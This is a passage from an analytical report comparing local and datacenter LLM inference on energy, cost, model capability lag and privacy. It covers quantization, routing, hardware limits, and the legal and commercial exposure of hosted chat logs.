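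By contrast, *GreenBench* (2026) reports that an Apple M4 Pro uses 16 to 44 times less energy per token than an H100 serving one user. But it assumes that the whole Mac draws about 10 W, less than a quarter of what Alvarez and colleagues measured on an older MacBook. Its carbon figures are also about a hundredth of what its energy figures imply. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a Mac has such a large advantage, even over an H100 serving only one user.

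#### Fewer bits do not always save energy

Quantization should reduce energy use because the chip reads fewer bytes per token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 to 4 bits per weight cut energy by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points at each halving. Delavande and colleagues found no such benefit during decode. In their tests, 8-bit weights often used two to three times as much energy as 32-bit ones, because the software had to unpack the weights before each calculation and the chip spent much of its time waiting.

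Differences in software probably explain the disagreement. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used number formats that recent chips can handle directly, whereas Delavande and colleagues compressed the weights with an add-on library. On the two phones that Guégain and Coignion tested, 4-bit models used the least energy, and going down to 2 bits didn't reduce it further.

### What chip measurements leave out

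Cooling and power conversion add to a datacenter's energy use. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), which compares local and hosted models on a specialised modelling task, gives a typical PUE range of 1.2 to 1.5 for datacenters with H100s and a PUE of 1.02 for a Mac Studio in an office. Even at 1.5, this overhead would reduce a 12-fold datacenter advantage only to about eightfold.

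Idle power matters more when a server has few users. The same paper estimates that a shared cloud service uses about 4 to 6 times less energy per query than a Mac Studio, but that a company's own H100 server, busy 30% of the time, uses twice as much as the Mac. That server wouldn't work as described, because its two H100s hold 160 GB and the model, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 336 GB at 4 bits. The printed formula for the server also gives 16 Wh per query, not the paper's stated 37 Wh. The point about idle servers is sound, but the phone measurements are better evidence for it.

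Network energy is probably small for text, since a 500-token answer is only a few kilobytes. The user's device also uses some energy while waiting for a hosted answer and displaying it. Guégain and Coignion count this by adding the energy used by a phone running the ChatGPT app.

Manufacture makes a much bigger difference in their results. They assume that running a model wears out the phone's battery and that owners then replace the whole phone. The carbon emitted in making the phone is therefore spread over all the energy the battery can deliver in its lifetime:

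manufacturing carbon per Wh = carbon from making the phone ÷ (battery voltage × capacity × number of charge cycles)

For the Pixel 8, manufacturing emissions come to 55,080 g ÷ (3.89 V × 4.575 Ah × 1,000), or 3.1 g of carbon dioxide equivalent per watt-hour. The electricity would add about 0.7 g on India's grid, based on *GreenBench*'s figure, and less on cleaner grids. Manufacture accounts for 88 to 90% of the phones' total impact per token. Guégain and Coignion see no realistic way for local use to match a server that processes requests in batches.

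That conclusion depends heavily on why people replace their phones. If an owner would have bought a new phone at the same time, or replaces only the battery, running a model causes little or none of the manufacturing carbon. The phone would still use three times as much energy per token. This argument hardly applies to desktop computers, which have no battery to wear out.

### What routing saves

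Software called a router can send easy questions to a small local model and hard ones to a large hosted model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated such a system for a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. Four small models ran on M4 Max machines, one query at a time, and Qwen3-235B ran on Nvidia H200 datacenter chips in batches of 16.

A perfect router would have sent 80.7% of the queries to the small models and saved 80.4% of the energy compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B. A router that was right 80% of the time would have saved 64.3% of the energy and 59% of the cost. These savings are almost exactly proportional to the router's accuracy because, in the simulation, every mistake sends an easy question to the large model. A real router would also send some hard questions to a small model, and users would get worse answers to them.

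The energy saving also looks too large. Assuming every query uses the same energy in the cloud, moving 80.7% of queries to Macs can save 80.4% of the energy only if the Macs use almost none. But in the study's other results, Qwen3-8B used about 15,000 joules per query on an M4 Max. Larger cloud batches would shrink the saving further.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, not to the local hardware. A datacenter can serve those models too, and by the study's measurements it would use far less energy than local hardware. The researchers calculated the 59% cost saving from hosted prices for both the small and the large models, such as $0.138 per million output tokens for Qwen3-8B and $0.88 for Qwen3-235B. A customer might therefore get that saving by choosing smaller hosted models, without running anything locally.

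### What a home machine costs

Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions a day, with 2,000 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer. Over 30 days, this comes to 6 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected August 2025 prices for Qwen3-32B of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.45 per million output tokens. At those prices, the hosted bill would be $1.28 a month.

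The Mac Studio from the earlier example could generate the same answers in about 17 hours a month, using 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh). At an assumed electricity price of $0.20 per kWh, that costs 49 cents, plus a little more for reading the prompts. Leaving the computer on for the rest of the month would add 84 cents. So the electricity costs about as much as the hosted service.

The main cost is the machine. If it costs $2,000 and lasts four years, it adds about $42 a month, more than 30 times the hosted bill. Each extra $500 spent on memory would add about $10 a month, eight times the hosted bill in this example. Goedecke, in *No, local models will not win*, notes that home set-ups have become significantly more expensive over the past year, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that rising memory prices could delay larger models on personal devices.

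Heavy use narrows the cost gap. If the Mac generated tokens continuously, it would produce about 64 million a month at a total cost of $63. The hosted service would charge about $54 for the same output and a matching share of input. Running four agents in parallel, each with 8,000 tokens of context, could raise the Mac's monthly output to 174 million tokens. The hosted service would charge $78 for that output alone, so the Mac would be cheaper. But these are theoretical speeds, and few people have enough work to keep four agents busy around the clock. Any fall in hosted prices since August 2025 would increase the use needed for the Mac to break even.

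### Is the thirtyfold estimate right?

Goedecke estimates that running a model locally takes about 30 times the resources of running it in a datacenter. Part of the gap comes from hardware, since a B200 datacenter chip has about three times the arithmetic speed and nearly four times the memory bandwidth per watt of an RTX 4090 gaming card. Sharing the chip among many users would have to account for the remaining factor of 8 to 10.

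A thirtyfold gap in energy use between a desktop machine and a datacenter is possible but towards the high end. It matches the raw results from *Intelligence per Watt*, but correcting for the likely error in the Mac's power readings would reduce the gap to about 11-fold for one of the two models. For phones running small models, the measured gap is only threefold. With very short conversations and a large batch, the gap could exceed thirtyfold.

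How the cost of running a model locally compares with that of a hosted service depends mostly on how often the owner uses the machine. The Mac in the example costs over 30 times as much as the hosted service, but the two would cost about the same if the Mac ran constantly. Goedecke also estimates that electricity for a home set-up costs $50 to $300 a month. At $0.20 per kWh, that would mean a constant draw of between 350 W and 2,100 W, which fits a set of busy gaming cards rather than an occasional user's Mac.

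For local AI, the lack of simultaneous requests to batch seems to matter more than the choice of chip. Dborin, whose company Doubleword builds software for cheap, non-urgent inference, compared consumer and datacenter chips in *Chasing Cheap Tokens*. Four rented RTX 4090s handled 500 simultaneous requests for $0.024 per million output tokens, versus $0.039 on an H100. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so each card could hold a full copy. Large models have to be split across cards, and gaming cards are slow at exchanging data. Still, the test shows that consumer hardware can be economical when enough people share it.

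### The case for using idle devices

The calculation changes if people already own the hardware. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, estimates that the United States has 70 to 80 million personal computers with AI chips, which sit idle most of the day. It argues that using these computers would add 30 to 40% to the country's inference capacity without new datacenters or grid connections. Three of the four authors also worked on *Intelligence per Watt*, and they accept that datacenter chips are more efficient when running the same model.

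The financial argument for running models locally is strong. In the example above, a person who already owns the Mac and leaves it on anyway pays about 50 cents a month to generate the answers, less than half the hosted price. A similar argument applies to old hardware that would otherwise go to waste. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which runs a 70-billion-parameter model on second-hand $60 chips, reports the chips' carbon emissions in two ways, one of which counts emissions from manufacturing as zero.

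The capacity estimate is much weaker. Dunnmon and colleagues compare arithmetic speed, with 70 million computers at 150 trillion operations per second against 14 million datacenter chips at 2,000 trillion. But when a computer serves one user, decode speed depends on memory bandwidth, not arithmetic speed. A Mac Studio produces 23 tokens per second in the earlier example with 8,000 tokens of context, while a B200 shared by 64 users produces about 3,400. Seventy million Macs would therefore equal roughly 475,000 B200s. Even if the datacenter chips in the estimate were only a third as fast as a B200, the personal computers would add about 10% to capacity if they all matched a Mac Studio, and many are slower.

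Dunnmon and colleagues also claim that a hybrid system could answer two to four times as many queries. Much of this gain again comes from using smaller models. Under their assumptions, a router with 80% accuracy would let the country answer 3.2 times as many queries. If datacenters ran the same small model without help from personal computers, they could answer about 2.5 times as many.

Homes and offices already have grid connections, while new datacenters can wait years for theirs, so running models locally has an advantage where connections are the bottleneck. But power stations still have to generate the electricity, as Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledge. Seventy million computers drawing 145 W each would need about 10 gigawatts if they all ran at once, and they would use more energy per answer than a datacenter running the same model.

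Counting only the power a device uses above its idle level doesn't help much either. In tests by Zähl and colleagues, the RTX 4060 Ti drew 119 W when running Qwen2.5 7B and 20 W when idle, so subtracting the idle power lowers the energy per token by only 17%.

### When local inference is cheaper

Local inference saves money when someone already owns a machine that can run a good enough model. Buying a machine for the purpose makes financial sense only if it will be busy most of the time, preferably with several conversations or agents at once. An office that shares one computer is more likely to keep it that busy than a single person at home. A local machine can also be cheaper than a dedicated server that would be idle most of the time.

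A small local model uses less energy than a large hosted one only if the difference in model size outweighs the datacenter's greater efficiency. Dunnmon and colleagues compare a hosted model with 22 billion active parameters to a local one with 3.6 billion, which needs about a sixth of the arithmetic per token. On a phone that is three times less efficient than a datacenter, the small model would use roughly half as much energy as the hosted model. On a desktop that is 11 times less efficient, it would use nearly twice as much. A busy datacenter running the small model would use less energy than any of these options.

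## What fits on a personal device and how far it trails the best models

A local model's usefulness depends largely on what fits in the device's memory. The best models for gaming cards and laptops have improved quickly since 2024, mainly because developers have made models more capable without using more memory. On public tests, they trail the best hosted models by roughly 6 to 12 months. The gap is probably wider on long tasks, which can also take a personal computer days to finish.

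### What limits a device

A graphics card needs enough memory for the weights, the KV cache and the software's working space. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the largest model that would fit on each of two Nvidia gaming cards. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, each about 7% larger than a gigabyte) for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for working space. On these assumptions, the 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion parameters and the 32 GB RTX 5090 about 40 billion. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on safety risks, uses a similar limit of 30 billion parameters for models that increasingly run on low-cost hardware.

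Epoch AI's cache allowance is too large for some recent models. At 8 bits per number, Qwen3-32B's cache takes up only about 1 GiB for the same conversation. With a cache that small, the RTX 5090 could hold about 53 billion parameters.

Bandwidth limits how much of that memory is useful. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on Hugging Face, tracks the models that ran on the most expensive MacBook Pro between May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, while its bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 GB per second. A dense model with 70 billion parameters fits easily in memory at 4 bits, but the chip has to read about 40 GB to generate each token, so the M4 Max version could produce only 8 to 12 tokens per second.

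Heat matters most on phones. The TerminalBytes blog post *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) reports that a Mac Studio drew 64 W in its graphics processor and 6 W in its main processor while generating text. A desktop's fans can remove that much heat all day, but phones have no fans, and the iPhone 16 Pro slowed sharply in the tests described earlier.

### How developers make models fit

#### Quantization

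Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values (16 at 4 bits). The software divides the weights into blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block, so the same 16 values can represent large weights in one block and small weights in another. Because the scaling factors take up space and developers often keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision, a file labelled as 4-bit can average more than 4 bits per weight. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running the 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model from a 17 GB file labelled as 4-bit, which is about 5 bits per weight.

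Compression still saves a lot of memory. According to *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, the same model needs 56 GB of memory at 16 bits, 31 GB at 8, 16 to 19 GB at 4 and 7 to 8 GB at 1.

Quantizing a model to 4 bits reduces its quality only slightly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the usual loss for dense models at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several difficult tests. The best laptop model of May 2026 scored 47 on this index. The loss is much greater at very low precision, and TerminalBytes describes the result of a 1-bit test of Qwen3.8 27B as "brain damage".

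Mixing precisions can limit the loss. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, does not fit on a laptop at full precision. One programmer published a version that stores most of the experts at about 2 bits per weight and the layers that every token uses at 8 bits. The file is 80.8 GB, an average of 2.3 bits per weight. This probably works because a rounding error in one expert affects only the tokens that use that expert.

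#### Mixture-of-experts models and slower memory

Mixture-of-experts designs have made large models much faster on laptops. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion at a time. The M4 Max laptop ran it at 40 to 60 tokens per second, about five times as fast as the dense 70-billion-parameter model.

Mixture-of-experts models run faster than dense models of similar quality but need more memory. Epoch AI notes that they perform better than dense models with the same number of active parameters but worse than dense models with the same total number. A fast gaming card with little memory may therefore do better with a dense model.

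If a model doesn't fit, the software can leave some experts in slower memory, such as the computer's solid-state drive. It keeps the shared layers and the most frequently used experts in fast memory, and fetches other experts when a token needs them. If the reads happen one after the other, the time is:

time per token = fast-memory data ÷ fast bandwidth + slow-memory data ÷ slow bandwidth

Fetching even a small share of the weights from a drive slows the model down a lot. At 2.3 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Flash's 13 billion active parameters take up 3.7 GB. A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second could read them in 6 milliseconds, for a maximum of about 165 tokens per second. If a tenth of them came from a drive that reads 7 GB per second, each token would take 58 milliseconds and the maximum would fall to 17 tokens per second.

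*Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which experimental software called Colibrì runs a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 GB of main memory, enough for less than 2% of the model at a time. Ferreira describes the software as slow.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer has a larger model answer many prompts, often showing its reasoning, and trains a small model to produce similar text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on stronger models' output as one way companies with less computing power can keep up with the leaders. Distillation doesn't change the small model's size or its speed per token.

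The gains from distillation can be large but uneven. In scores Epoch AI collected, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B got 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A version that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 model got 62%. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, the score rose only from 70% to 74%. The higher starting score may explain part of the difference, but a small model also has less room to store facts. The distilled version takes longer to answer because it writes out its reasoning first.

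#### Smaller KV caches

A long conversation needs a larger cache, which leaves less memory for the weights and slows decoding. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the M4 Max and M5 Max laptops lose 30 to 50% of their speed past about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models become hard to use past 64,000. Mixture-of-experts models can slow down especially sharply because the chip reads few weights for each token, so the cache soon makes up much of the data it reads.

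An 8-bit cache saves memory on a device too, but loses some precision. Compression like DeepSeek-V3's needs about a quarter as much cache per token as Qwen3-32B at 16 bits, but adds arithmetic. Other designs limit some layers to a fixed number of recent tokens. The cache for those layers stops growing, but they can't directly use earlier parts of the conversation.

### The best models for each device

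Phones can comfortably run models with about 3 or 4 billion parameters, which take up 1.5 to 2 GB when stored at 4 bits each. Apple's current AFM 3 Core is in this range, as is Tencent's open-weight Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025.

The leading choice for a gaming card is Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* scores it 52, the highest of 135 open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. The main alternative, Meta's Muse Glimmer, came out a few days earlier (Dent, 2026, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*). The dense 30-billion-parameter model accepts text and images and supports over 100 languages (Open Magazine, 2026, *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop*). Qwen3.8 27B was still a standard recommendation on 22 November, when the hardware seller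 GPU Partner published *A beginner's guide to Local AI with Inkling, Qwen, and Unsloth*. The guide also covers Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines.

A 128 GB laptop can run all of these and some much larger models. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash, released on 24 April, scored highest with 47 points. Qwen3.6 27B, released two days earlier, scored 46 and needed only 15 GB. Artificial Analysis tested both at full precision, so DeepSeek's one-point lead may disappear on a laptop, where its weights lose more precision than Qwen's. Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 comes from a newer version of the index, so it isn't directly comparable with either.

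On 12 November 2026, Edge0 (2026) released Edge0-145B, an open-weight model with 145 billion parameters that runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens per second. Its peak memory use is 29 GB, although its weights would take 72.5 GB at 4 bits each. The software must therefore store the weights at an average of 1.6 bits or less, or keep many of them outside main memory. Edge0 says the model's coding and reasoning results are competitive with those of specific frontier cloud models.

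The most capable open-weight models remain too large for these devices. The largest open model in the Qwen3.8 family has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Unsloth lists its smallest 1-bit version at 397 GB. That version would fit on an Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, but not on any laptop discussed here.

### How far open models trail closed ones

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The comparison includes models of any size, even those that need a datacenter. Epoch AI measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

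For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best available model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of these samples. This test is generous to open models, and requiring the open model's actual score to be higher would lengthen the lag to six months.

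Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in understanding photos of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

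A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public, compared with four to six months on public tests. It measured the gap as the time an open model took to match a score after a closed model first reached it.

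### How far personal devices trail the frontier

The gap is wider for models that have to fit on a personal device. An Epoch AI estimate from August 2025, now over a year old, put models that run on a single top gaming graphics card 6 to 12 months behind the best models. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* covers a more recent period, but it measures progress on one kind of laptop, not how far local models trail the best models.

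| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 46 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 47 |

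The post calculates that local "intelligence" doubled every 10.7 months. But doubling a test score does not mean doubling intelligence, and the low starting score of 10 makes the growth look faster. The list also doesn't always show the best model available, since the March 2025 model scored lower than one that already ran on the same laptop. Still, the improvement is large, and almost none of it can have come from hardware.

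Epoch AI's 2026 scores suggest a lag of roughly ten months. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026. At 4 bits, a model of this size takes up about 19 GB, so it fits on a gaming card. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the real lag could be shorter.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, estimates that personal hardware trails the frontier by years. Public benchmarks don't support that for gaming cards, but they come closer to supporting it for phones. Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, similar to the 60% that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 11 months earlier. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, below the 70% that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 17 months earlier, in February 2024.

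Private tests might also bring the estimate for gaming cards closer to Brundage's. If small models fall further behind on private tests by as much as open models in general do, their lag would grow from ten months to about 14. It would reach several years only if benchmarks failed to measure even more of what makes the best models useful.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag can double depending on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, models that run on gaming cards trailed the best models by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. Developers can train for exam questions with fixed answers more easily than for the open-ended questions Arena users ask.

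Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because they find the products built around it better and partly because benchmarks don't fully reflect real tasks. Private tests reduce the problem of training for the test but can exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. Testers sometimes use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies may serve a slightly worse version of an open model.

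Small differences in reliability matter much more on long tasks. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, while one that succeeds 97% of the time has a 5% chance. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by only two percentage points. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the actual difference on long tasks may be smaller.

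In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed further behind on a long task than on short ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because AISI had fewer scenarios of this kind. AISI also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for one step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

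### What slow generation adds

A personal computer may also need a long time to generate enough tokens for its model to do its best work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study that measured how long a hacking task a model could complete, counted in hours of human work. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours when given two million tokens and 10.5 hours when given ten million.

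The faster M4 Max has a theoretical limit of 34 tokens per second with the 16 GB model from the earlier example. At that speed, ten million tokens take:

10,000,000 ÷ 34 ≈ 294,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 days

If generation slowed by 30 to 50% in a long conversation, ten million tokens would take between five and seven days. Generating the 100 million tokens that AISI allows per run would take 34 days even at full speed. The real times could be shorter, because a token budget can include text that the model only reads, which is much faster. Generating ten million tokens would take about 24 hours at the 116 tokens per second that Erdil calculated for a hosted DeepSeek-V3.

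Small models often reach high scores by generating more text. Qwen3.8 27B produced 160 million tokens on the tests behind its score of 52, while the median for comparable models was 43 million. Running the tests one at a time at 34 tokens per second would take 54 days. Willison asked the model for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle and waited 21 minutes while it generated 22,276 reasoning tokens at its default reasoning setting, the highest of three. The lower settings are faster, but the model may perform worse with them than its benchmark score suggests.

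Slow generation matters less for background work. TerminalBytes reports using Qwen3.8 27B to summarise news feeds and to rename and file scanned documents, and describes it as the first local model trustworthy enough to do such jobs unsupervised.

### Will the gap last?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) argues that powerful AI can become widely available without the leaders losing their advantage. Better chips provide more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms reach the same result with less arithmetic. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

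As training gets cheaper, more people can train a model with a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every year. A company with $100 million gets the capability immediately, while one with $10 million waits a little over three years. By then, the first company can use the same budget to train a model that would originally have cost $1 billion.

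Pilz and colleagues describe cases in which the lead shrinks. For example, once software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, further spending brought little benefit and others could catch up. The lead matters most in contests such as financial trading, where a slight advantage over a rival can be very valuable.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the AI they train themselves, but local users mostly download weights that someone else paid to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing the weights spreads a model's capabilities immediately and irreversibly. The delay for local users therefore depends on what developers publish and how soon it fits on a device.

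Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the leaders' advantage to shrink even if they keep increasing their spending. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of training can remove. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the one before.

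The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. The leader moves ahead at first, but both models approach the same minimum loss. With the paper's figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is then spending over 300,000 times as much. An older estimate of the exponent would delay the peak to about year ten, so the timing is uncertain.

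Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only run models to catch up even faster. Based on falling prices, they assume that a fixed budget per token pays for a model effectively nine times larger every year. This assumption fits customers of hosted services better than laptop owners, because laptop memory has grown much more slowly.

Their own evidence is mixed. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models and cheap hosted ones shrank, but the gap between the best models and models of a fixed size stayed constant or grew. Size matters more than price on a device with limited memory. The first gap may also have shrunk only because the best models have little room left to improve on that test.

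Other evidence is divided too. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found that LM Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year for models that fit on a gaming card and 80 for the best models overall. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models now take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They base this on the first leading closed model of each era, which may no longer be the best by the time an open model matches it. Their latest figure is 4.8 months, the time taken to pass Claude Opus 4.5, but passing GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests, took six months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. The forum analysis also found that the gap has grown since January 2025.

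The argument for a shrinking gap is strongest for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models trained through trial and error or on AI-generated text. These methods can teach skills that go beyond imitating people, so the best models may be able to stay further ahead than the loss formula predicts. For tasks that can only be done so well, such as summarising a letter, a local model may be good enough even if the gap never shrinks.

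## What local inference keeps private and what it does not

Running a model locally keeps the conversation away from an AI provider, which removes most of the ways outsiders could read it. But it doesn't protect the text from someone who gains access to the device, and local software can create sensitive records of its own.

### Who can see a hosted conversation

A hosted service normally has to process the user's text in readable form, although some newer services use special hardware to hide it from the operator. Encryption protects the text on its way to the provider's servers, which then decrypt it. Providers usually keep a copy for some time, and that copy can reach people the user did not expect.

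Google's staff and contractors read a subset of Gemini chats to judge and improve the answers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but a pasted letter can still contain the user's name and address.

Chats can also become training data, and models memorise some of the text they learn from. In 2023, researchers led by Milad Nasr got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training text, including real people's contact details. The passages came from the web, so the experiment shows only that private chats could leak this way, not that any have. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deletion doesn't change models already trained on the chat.

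Stored chats can also leak through a break-in or a mistake. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held over a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it, but it is unclear whether anyone else had found it first.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

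In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to look for evidence in deleted chats. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most customers of the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

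OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings, according to beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If an American deleted a chat that June, expecting it to be gone within 30 days, OpenAI could therefore still have it months later.

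Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers about 20 million anonymised chat logs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. OpenAI appealed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Anonymising a log removes account details, but what people write about their own lives may still identify them.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The company then put its platform and its users' chats up for sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The buyer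 would also receive users' IP addresses, which can help identify them, and the risk scores Character.AI had given some of them.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to stop the sale of the chats. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, and objected that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour deletion requests. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract's privacy promises would end once the sale closed.

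On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, with an offer of over $32 million. The bidder had been formed less than three weeks earlier. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI argues that it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will want their chat histories. It adds that the new owner is committed to high privacy standards and will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

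The new owner needs the chats to run the same service. But a commitment in a press statement is weaker than a duty in the contract, and Character.AI's users had no say in who would hold their conversations next.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone watching the network can learn about a hosted conversation without getting hold of the provider's copy. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its length:

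size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + a constant

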